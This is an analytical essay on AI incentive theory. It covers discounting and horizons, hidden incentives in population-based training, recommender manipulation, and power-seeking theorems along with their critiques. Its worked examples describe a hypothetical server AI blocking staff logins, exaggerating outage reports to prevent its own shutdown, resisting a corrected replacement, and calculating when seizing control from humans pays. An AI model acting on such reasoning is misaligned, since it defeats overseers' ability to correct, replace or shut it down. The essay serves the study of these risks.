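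The horizon in hours or days depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, a system that acts once a minute has an effective horizon of 100 minutes, and one that acts once a day has an effective horizon of 100 days. An effective horizon of a year with one-minute steps requires a γ of about 0.999998. γ alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a system has any reason to act for the sake of outcomes months away.

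Economists call an agent with a higher γ more patient. In *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*, Quah and Strulovici (2009) prove that in almost any problem of choosing when to stop, the best time to stop is later for a more patient agent. Their result applies when the agent itself chooses, as in deciding when to scrap a machine. A model of an AI system that other people can stop must also include the risk that they will.

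A finite episode provides a real cut-off because rewards after its last step are not counted. In a simulated day with hourly steps, the server system has 24 rewards left at midnight and one at 23:00.

### When it pays to remove a risk

Consider a system that earns 1 per step. After each step there is a 5 per cent risk that the staff stop it for good, after which it earns nothing. For a one-off cost of 5 it can remove this risk, perhaps by moving to a machine that the staff can't switch off. If it doesn't pay, the chance that it is still running after t steps is 0.95ᵗ, so the expected discounted return is

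1 + 0.95γ + (0.95γ)² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95γ)

If it pays at the start, it collects every reward, and the return is 1/(1 − γ) − 5.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value without paying | Value with paying | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10.3 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 95.0 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 995.0 | 980.4 |

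At γ = 0.9 the system does better by accepting the risk, and at γ = 0.99 it does far better by removing it. The better choice changes near γ = 0.924, an effective horizon of about 13 steps. This change comes from the horizon alone and doesn't require a designer to reward survival, since the reward per step, the risk and the reward given up to remove it stay the same.

The gap becomes so large because the 5 per cent risk of shutdown by staff acts as a second discount. A system that doesn't remove this risk runs for 20 steps on average, so its value can't rise above 20 however patient it is. Removing the risk lifts that limit. The last column also shows why a fixed penalty for tampering with the off switch may fail. A total penalty of 10 would deter the system at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 the penalty would have to exceed 83. Thornley (2024) proves a more general version of this trade-off, in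 which more patient agents will give up more to influence whether someone presses their shutdown button.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses nearly the same model to ask when an AI would gain by taking control from humans. In his version, the system earns nothing in the step when it takes control. With γ = 0.99 and a risk of only 1 per cent per step, continuing under human control is worth about 50 steps of reward. Taking control is worth 99 steps minus any further loss from doing so, so the system gains by taking control unless that loss reaches almost 49 steps of reward.

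Saklakov makes the strong assumption that the attempt always succeeds, but this matters less when the horizon is long. Suppose a failed attempt in the 5 per cent example gets the system stopped at once. At γ = 0.95, the attempt must succeed about 76 per cent of the time to be worthwhile, but at γ = 0.99, 22 per cent is enough because the possible gain is much larger.

Whether anyone else can do the work matters more. In the example, the system receives no reward after it stops, but an objective based on the website's uptime would still produce reward while the staff ran the servers by hand. If they kept the website up 90 per cent of the time, stopping the AI system would reduce the reward by only 0.1 per step. Giving up 5 to avoid being stopped would then be worthwhile only if γ were above about 0.985, an effective horizon of around 65 steps instead of 13. A competent replacement therefore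 weakens the incentive, although a long enough horizon restores it.

These calculations describe the best policy for a system that knows the risk and has a way to remove it. A trained system might not know the risk, or might not pursue its reward in this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial further assumptions to support fears of catastrophic resistance to shutdown. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to connect training to such behaviour, and finds that with a higher discount factor, a larger share of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That result assumes, among other things, that the agent learns one goal at random from all the goals compatible with training.

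Finite episodes have a similar threshold. Without discounting, a system that doesn't give up 5 units of reward expects 20 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ) from an episode of N steps, and one that gives them up at the start gets N − 5. Over 16 steps the values are 11.2 and 11, so keeping the 5 units is slightly better. Over 17 steps they are 11.6 and 12, so giving them up is better. In an episode of 100 steps, the incentive to give them up disappears once only 16 steps remain, but a system that maximised its return would have given them up long before then. The company could remove the incentive in this example by keeping episodes to 16 steps or fewer, as long as nothing that happens after an episode affects how training scores the actions within it.

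## How a training setup can reward longer plans than intended

Short episodes remove an incentive only if later events have no effect on training. Suppose the company trains the server system with γ = 0, so that the reward for each command is the website's uptime over the next hour. A backup slows the website while it runs, so training should teach the network to skip backups. But the company also runs ten versions of the network on ten groups of servers, and each month it replaces the two with the worst uptime with copies of the two with the best. A version that makes backups recovers faster from disk failures, so the company is likely to copy it. For the same reason, it might copy a version that blocks the staff's login before a planned shutdown. The whole procedure therefore favours behaviour that improves uptime over a month, even though the written objective covers only an hour.

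Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave an early demonstration of this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. It can be harmless or even useful, as when a collision-warning device makes collisions rarer. It becomes a problem when a system scores higher by changing its inputs in a way the designer didn't intend.

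An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would teach the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the trained system behaves that way. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. If training treats each click separately, this incentive may stay hidden, because the readers' departure improves only later predictions. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive readers away may be too hard.

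This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. If a recommender keeps all its readers, its training may have hidden the incentive, or the recommender may just be too weak to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that any learner should pursue an incentive once training reveals it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a past self

In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent's move is always its own previous action. The rewards are:

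| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating, but cooperating raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should defect. They want it to defect because an agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its position later.

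Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method learned to defect. If an agent cooperated at the previous step, its current reward is 1 higher whichever action it takes. This bonus is the same for both actions, so it cancels when training compares them, and defecting still gives the higher reward.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, the program ranked the learners by their reward on the most recent step, overwrote the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly altered settings such as the learning rate. The reward table and γ stayed the same, but the learners often learned to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

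A similar test using a prediction task showed the same pattern. The learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best predictions were 0 for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. Predicting above 0.5 raised the expected squared error by at least 0.25 at the current step but reduced the error later. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never made such predictions, while those trained with population-based training often did.

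### Why the agents cooperated

One explanation is that selection covers a longer period than the reward does. If the program compares learners after ten steps, cooperation at step nine has already raised the reward at step ten. To test this explanation separately, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learner that maximised the total reward over the last T steps. The agents then cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

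But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1. The researchers attribute this to the correlation between an agent's successive actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher.

In an example adapted from their appendix, five learners all cooperate, each in its own copy of the game, until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the program copies it over another learner. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first defection. After that, both defectors earn −1/2 per step while the cooperators still earn 0, and the program overwrites the defectors with cooperators. Each selection is based on only one step's reward, but that reward depends on what the learner did before.

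Correlation between consecutive actions can have this effect without any selection among learners. Q-learning, another standard method, estimates how good each action is and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate is the average reward that has followed the action. If half of the agent's defections and half of its cooperations came after cooperation, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so defections often follow defections and get a reward of −1/2, while cooperations mostly follow cooperations and get 0. Whenever defecting has the higher estimate, the agent defects several times in a row and that estimate falls again.

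In 3 of the first 5 runs in the paper, the Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Both estimates settled near −0.07 in such runs. Given the reward table, this means that about 93 per cent of cooperations followed a cooperation and 57 per cent of defections followed a defection. These rates fit an agent that cooperates about 86 per cent of the time.

The result is fragile. In a larger set that includes those five runs, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated. Each agent also had to start in the cooperative state, with an invented memory of having defected and received −1/2. Without this kind of start, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

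### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next reward of whichever learner takes its place, so it gains no advantage when the program compares the learners. In the server example, the company could rotate its ten versions among the ten groups of servers every hour. If one version blocked the staff's login, the other versions would get most of the extra uptime.

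Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. Context swapping also prevented the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating in any run.

It worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where a small neural network predicted which of ten types of article a reader would click. The network's predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article there increased that type of reader's interest in its topic, and readers became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning what readers liked, or by changing what they liked and which of them came back.

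Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, using 20 networks in each. Population-based training made the networks accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Better accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because among equally accurate networks, those trained this way caused more change once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, although they caused less below that level. The researchers designed the simulation so that such changes could happen, so the trials are evidence about the effect of the training method, not about how real readers behave.

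Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think context swapping doesn't suit this setting because each copy of the environment develops a different readership, so the best predictions for one may be wrong for another. The same problem would arise if the company's server groups ran different software.

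### Recommenders trained for long-run engagement

Some platforms now deliberately lengthen the horizon. *RecoMind* (2025), a paper on recommender training, says that models trained to predict a user's immediate response produce short-term gains but can lead to repetitive content. It instead uses reinforcement learning to increase satisfaction over a whole session. Pinterest has gone beyond single sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewarding a recommender when users have deeper sessions or take up new interests. The company has deployed these rewards in several parts of its service, and they improved measures of engagement and retention in randomised online tests. These measures can't show whether the recommender is serving people's interests better or changing those interests so that they are easier to serve.

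Simulations can separate the two, because the researchers know what the simulated users want. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The long-horizon system achieved more engagement (7.49 against 5.71), partly by moving users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. The items users chose scored −0.08 with the long-horizon system and 1.99 with the myopic one when judged by the users' initial preferences.

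The researchers changed the training objective to favour items that also suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. With this change, the long-horizon system's engagement fell to 5.28, while its score by users' initial preferences rose to 6.21. The researchers had deliberately chosen a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they caution that real users may respond differently.

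Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a similar strategy with political content. Their Q-learning system consistently learned to polarise simulated users with early recommendations, then get more reliable clicks by recommending content that matched the views it had induced. They object that Krueger and colleagues' population-based training doesn't represent the reinforcement-learning recommenders in recent research, but their own simulation is much smaller than a real platform. In both this study and the 2022 simulation, the designers had asked for long-run engagement, so a long planning horizon was to be expected, even if the systems' methods were surprising.

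Shortening the horizon doesn't always help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until a recommender exposes him to them. The first exposure earns the system −100, each later one earns 100, and leaving Bob alone earns 10 per step. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, a system earns 100 by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and only 30 by leaving him alone.

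Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a myopic system has a reason to use it that a long-horizon system may lack. Carroll and colleagues report that discouraging clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. They warn that a horizon long enough to do this could also give a system reason to encourage addiction. No single horizon removes the incentive for every kind of influence, so a designer has to ask which kinds the chosen horizon rewards.

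### The episode that training actually uses

The word "episode" can hide these differences. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the designer gives a reward for, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly pressures the system to care about consequences. If training lasts from January to July, this period can't exceed six months, because later results can't have changed the parameters, and it may be much shorter. Training can still produce a system whose goals extend beyond this period, but it doesn't directly penalise a system for ignoring later consequences.

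In Carlsmith's example, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward today or give 10 units to tomorrow's agent, and the designer calls each day an episode. A simple policy-gradient method may only incentivise the agent to optimise within a single day, because the update doesn't credit yesterday's choice for today's better position, though Carlsmith is somewhat unsure of the details. Developers could also train 1,000 agents on 100 games of *StarCraft* each and keep the one that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice reward in early games to do better in the last one, even if each update considers only one game. Carlsmith adds that this selection may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

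The distinction also matters for language models that act over many turns. Training often credits each reply with rewards that arrive later in the task, even though a developer might think of each reply as a separate episode. If a reply persuades the user to grant more access, and that access helps the model earn reward ten turns later, training could make such replies more likely. In this case the incentivised episode is at least as long as the whole task.

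Some methods extend it across several attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, let a model try a task up to three times and write a reflection after each failure. With their default setting, the return that training assigns to the start of the first attempt is

return of attempt 1 + 0.6 × return of attempt 2 + 0.36 × return of attempt 3

Ordinary training on separate attempts includes only the first term. The added terms reward the model for using its first attempt to gather information, even if that attempt fails. Success rates were higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping website. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also keeps the record of earlier episodes in the model's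 input.

Both methods reset the environment between attempts, so an attempt can help later ones only through the information it leaves behind. A system that trains on live servers, which aren't reset, could benefit from a password it changed or a program it left running in an earlier episode. Training that spread credit across episodes would reward it for making such changes.

Retraining also connects episodes. As with the outage forecasts, monthly retraining that only fits the latest logs doesn't reward the system for changing next month's logs, but such changes can still last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content-moderation campaign. The campaign changed what users did, and the recommender learned from their behaviour and altered their feeds. The platform remained more engaging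 after the campaign ended, which was not the campaign's purpose. The recommender didn't need a long-term plan for this, because its training data carried the campaign's effects forward.

The pressure changes if the company selects versions by their results after deployment, as it did with its outage forecaster, or trains directly on how users respond. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate vulnerable users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A company that kept the chatbot with the best average rating could therefore select a manipulative one and see nothing wrong in most of its conversations.

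To find the incentivised episode for its server system, the company would have to examine every step that changes or selects the network's parameters, including the monthly comparison of versions and any decision by staff to go back to an older one. For each step, it would need to know how long after a command the command's results could still affect that step's outcome. If the company never stops retraining, this period has no fixed upper limit.

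## When a system treats itself as a means to its objective

A system can plan far ahead without including itself in its plans. A program that schedules a shipping fleet for the next five years may work out every voyage without considering whether anyone will switch off the scheduler. A system has a reason to protect its own operation, as a means to its objective, when five conditions hold:

1. The objective scores outcomes that come after the system's present action.
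2. The system's model of the world includes its own future operation as a cause of those outcomes.
3. Some action available to the system affects that operation.
4. The objective is better served by this system than by whatever would replace it.
5. Nothing else in the objective cancels that difference.

The server system trained on a year's uptime could meet all five conditions before the March shutdown. The hours in March count towards its score, and it expects to prevent five hours of downtime that week if it is running. It can block the staff's login, the staff would do slightly worse by hand, and the written objective contains no penalty for locking them out. Blocking the login would then raise its score by five hours of uptime, minus any uptime lost in doing so.

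### Removing one condition at a time

If the company stops counting uptime at the end of February, the March shutdown can't change the score, so the system gains nothing by preventing it. The same is true if the company scores only the engineer's opinion of each command, given before the command runs.

Now suppose that March still counts, but the system predicts outages only from traffic and the age of the disks. Its model has no variable for whether the AI system is running, so reading the message about the shutdown doesn't change its uptime forecast. Trial and error in a simulator that includes shutdowns can partly make up for this, because training can reinforce blocking logins even if the network doesn't represent itself. Behavior learned this way may not carry over to a kind of shutdown that never occurred in training, but a system that models its own role could plan for one.

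The company could also put the off switch on hardware that the system can't reach. The system would still score higher by running in March, but it couldn't tamper with the switch. Keeping the switch out of its control is harder if the system writes reports to the people who decide when to use it, because a report that exaggerates the risk of an outage in March might prevent a shutdown as effectively as blocking a login.

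Finally, the company could deduct ten hours from the score if the system blocks the login, which is more than the five hours it gains by blocking. This works only for the actions the penalty covers, so if exaggerated reports aren't covered, the system still has a reason to write them.

### Why such a system would accept a better replacement

The remaining condition is that the system serves the objective better than its replacement would. This makes its self-protection different from a fear of death, because the system values itself only as a tool. Suppose it keeps the website up 99.5 per cent of the time and the company has built a new version that would manage 99.9 per cent. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the old system would allow about 44 hours of downtime and the new one about 9. By the old system's own objective, replacing it on 1 January would gain about 35 hours of uptime. The old system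 would therefore have a reason to argue against a delay if the staff wanted to postpone the change.

A system that is indifferent to being replaced may still be hard to stop, since it could leave a copy running elsewhere. Carlsmith notes that the usual instrumental goals cover exact copies of a system, and also slightly modified versions and later agents in the same training process if their objectives are similar enough.

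The system also judges its replacement by its present objective, even though the designers may now want a different one. Suppose the company realises that the objective should have included costs, and builds a version that saves money by letting the website go down on quiet nights. This version keeps the site up 98 per cent of the time, so the site is down for about 175 hours a year. The company prefers it, but the old system would lose 131 hours of uptime by allowing the replacement, compared with five hours for the week in March. The incentive to resist can therefore be strongest when the designers have found a mistake in the objective and most want to replace the system.

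### Drawing the incentive as a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams. One node in the diagram stands for the system's decision, one or more stand for its utility, which is the score it maximises, and the rest stand for other variables. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. For the March shutdown, the relevant part of the diagram is

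command today → AI system runs in March → website is up in March → total uptime

They define an instrumental control incentive over a variable X as a case in which, for every optimal policy,

E[ U(X_d) | observations ] ≠ E[ U | observations ]

Here U is the utility, and U(X_d) is the utility if X took the value it would have had under some decision d while everything else still followed from the policy. For example, suppose blocking the login causes one hour of downtime today and gains five hours in March, so the best policy blocks it and ends up four hours ahead of doing nothing. If the system blocked the login but was still switched off in March, as it would have been had it done nothing, it would end up one hour behind. The five-hour difference is what blocking the login achieves solely through the system's own operation.

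Everitt, Carey and their colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. "AI system runs in March" lies on such a path. The staff's skill at repairing servers doesn't, because today's command has no effect on it, even though more skilled staff would raise the system's score. The length of the log file doesn't either, because every command makes the log longer but its length doesn't affect uptime.

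A control incentive also differs from an incentive to respond. The company might want its system to stop when someone presses the shutdown button, which requires information to flow from the button to the system's decision. But the company doesn't want that decision to influence whether anyone presses the button.

The diagram is more useful for ruling out control incentives than for establishing them. There is no control incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are. If a path exists, some choice of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual numbers may not. The proofs show that such a choice exists by constructing an example. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criteria, and its constructed example makes the agent's utility depend entirely on the variable in question.

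The path therefore only partly covers the five conditions. Ending the count in February deletes the last arrow, and putting the switch out of reach deletes the first. But the diagram is the same whether the staff would allow five extra hours of downtime or five extra seconds, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of incentives. A penalty that exactly cancelled the gain would only add another path to the utility. The method also assumes an optimal policy, so we can't use it to tell whether a particular network understands that its own operation matters.

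The diagram can still help designers find a different objective. In the paper's example, the user's opinions lie on a path from a recommender's choice of posts to its reward for clicks. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions no longer raises the score, but choosing posts the user would like still does. The remedy depends on the model predicting what the user would click given their original opinions, without including the effect of earlier posts.

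Trained systems sometimes learn to control variables on such a path. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out. When the seekers began using ramps to get over the barriers, the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. It is unclear how much planning these agents did, and they learned to control resources in a game, not their own off switches.

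### Judging a changed goal

Changing a system's goal is also a kind of replacement. Tomorrow's program may have the same name and hardware, but if it pursues a different goal, today's objective may fare worse. Omohundro argued that an agent will therefore protect its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) tested when this argument holds.

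Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that rewrites its own utility function, so that every situation gets the highest score of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal, but assumes that the change won't affect how it behaves.
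- A realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and takes into account how the change will affect its behaviour.

The server system could face the same choice if it found a way to change its goal so that every hour counted, not just hours of uptime. Suppose it expects the website to be up for 8,700 hours this year if it keeps its goal, but only 3,000 if it changes the goal, because it would then stop making repairs.

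| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8,700 | 8,760 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 8,700 | 8,700 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8,700 | 3,000 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. A realistic agent may still change itself, but only into versions that act just as well, judged by its original goal. For instance, it could accept faster code that makes the same decisions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already concluded that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues' proof doesn't need that assumption.

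An intelligent agent will therefore preserve its goal only if it foresees how a change of goal would alter its behaviour and evaluates the result by its current goal. The server system compares itself with its replacement because it meets the same two conditions.

None of the three agents is clearly safe. The ignorant one may damage itself because it doesn't predict any harm from doing so. The hedonistic one may end up caring only about surviving to keep its perfect score, or it may be indifferent to being switched off. The realistic one would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistaken goal. If they had meant it to keep learning what its goal should be, it would have a reason to stop the learning. The theorem doesn't establish these predictions about resistance, because it covers only changes that an agent makes to itself and assumes that the agent knows what each change will do. It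 also doesn't rule out a realistic chess agent altering the chess program to report false wins.

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a network even if the network's current estimates would rate the resulting behaviour as worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) adds a check against this. When a reward differs enough from what the agent expected, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains only one on the new experience. It then scores both copies with the original agent's current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it lowered the score.

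The researchers tried this in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, all with flawed rewards. In one grid world, the agent was supposed to push a box up, but a faulty cell gave it 5 points each time it used the cell to move the box down. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws. Learners with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. Both kinds of learner started from the same network, which the researchers had trained on data without the exploits, so the ordinary learners had started with better values and then lost them.

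This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce goal preservation, at least in small agents that don't know they are being trained. It also illustrates why designers might want goal preservation. But the check depends on the starting values. It is guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than twice the error in the agent's estimates. If those estimates are badly wrong, it could also reject a useful correction.

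### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

The examples so far begin with a known objective, but we can also ask how common the incentive is among all possible objectives. Suppose the server system must end up permanently in one of four states, either shut down or running in one of three data centres. The objective assigns a reward to each state, and the system collects that reward at every step. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for three quarters of reward functions.

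The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of them, and one of the data centres does in the other 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) generalise this kind of count in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. In many models, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on leads to several possible outcomes, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands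 of outcomes open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring.

They define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best score the agent can achieve from there. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and scores are scaled so that horizons of different lengths are comparable, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better one. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve many possible goals, and needn't involve control over people.

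The main theorem applies when γ is 1 and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so that the rewards it passes on the way to its final state don't matter. Another of their results holds for every γ, but it requires the larger set of futures to contain an exact copy of the smaller, including the timing. Small changes can break that match. Suppose the system can shut down at once, but has to spend one step in a maintenance state before it reaches any of the three data centres. It then prefers to stay on if

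S < (1 − γ)W + γM

Here S is the reward for shutdown, W is the reward for the maintenance state and M is the highest of the three data-centre rewards. If all the rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, W averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4. The chance that S falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number itself, so the share of reward functions that favour staying on is

(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

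As γ approaches 0, the share approaches one half, because the choice then depends only on which of two single rewards is larger. The share is 72.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and approaches three quarters as γ approaches 1. A longer horizon raises the share here because it gives more weight to the part of the future in which the system has more options.

The theorem also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and can observe the full state of a world with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to generalise. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends part of the theory to nearly optimal policies. Each trained network would have to be checked to see whether it is close enough to optimal for this extension to apply.

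In this count, three quarters of the reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, but the same fraction make it optimal to avoid the first data centre, and the same fraction to avoid the second. The model also represents everything that happens after shutdown as one state with its own random reward. Under the uptime objective, that reward would depend on who ran the servers next and how well they did it, but the model reduces all of this to a single number.

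### Objections to the count

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems don't support the conclusion people draw from them. A catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A preference for staying switched on or keeping options open is much weaker. In the 2026 version of his critique, Thorstad adds that an agent could seek power in Turner's sense in order to save the whales. He also cites the philosopher Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

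This objection defeats any attempt to derive a catastrophe from the theorem alone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources to the detriment of others, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower other agents. The theorem is more reliable on the narrower question of whether an optimal agent would avoid being switched off.

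Thorstad also criticises the counting. He proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three data centres, then by the same arithmetic, nine out of twelve reward functions favour entering Dreamland. Either designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states, or a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike, in which case we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

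The second option seems right, so the incentive has to come from what the objective values. A system that maximises uptime gives every state in Dreamland the same low value, because it isn't looking after the website in any of them. Adding more of these states wouldn't give it an incentive to go there. The five conditions avoid this problem because they apply to one objective at a time and don't require counting. But they can't show how many of the objectives designers might choose would meet them.

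A related objection is that an agent acts on its actual reward function, not on rearrangements of it. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will prefer shutdown even if most rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. The number of such rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, but the theorem includes no model of how agents get their values. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes on paper doesn't show that he could easily have become a robber.

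Designers don't choose reward functions at random either, and Thorstad objects that the theorems make almost no assumptions about them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad wants an argument for that difficulty, and the server case suggests one. The company chose uptime because it wanted a reliable website, without considering the off switch, but a system that keeps a website reliable is useful largely because it continues to operate. Ordinary commercial aims may therefore favour staying on more often than random rewards do, because customers pay for things that take time. This argument relies on facts about what companies want, which are not part of the theorem.

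Thorstad also objects to the kind of mind that the theorems assume. The agent is supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, yet the theorems model it with simple reinforcement learning and without moral understanding, although existing language models already reproduce many human moral judgments. But an agent could understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Thorstad accepts that a superintelligent agent might lack moral motivation, and asks only that people argue for this instead of assuming it. Whether the server system would avoid actions it understands to be wrong depends on what training has taught it to care about besides uptime.

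### When an incentive is strong enough to act on

In a later essay, Carlsmith concedes part of this criticism. He writes that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. Seeking power has to be the agent's better choice overall, given everything it wants and could do, and it isn't enough for one part of its motivation to favour power. He groups the prerequisites for this into agency, motivation and incentive.

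The agency prerequisites concern how the system chooses what to do. It has to be able to compare plans and carry them out, and its behaviour in the case at hand has to come from that planning. A language model might be able to write a good plan without using one to decide what it does next. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to complete it, and the plans it considers must include one that involves seeking power. The uptime system could meet all five conditions and still leave the login alone because none of the plans it considered involved blocking it.

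To be motivated to seek power, a system must give at least a little weight to outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. The period required depends on how quickly the system can gain and use power.

For the incentive prerequisites, Carlsmith compares the system's best option that involves seeking power with its best option that doesn't. He illustrates this with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money she could keep only by living in hiding, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

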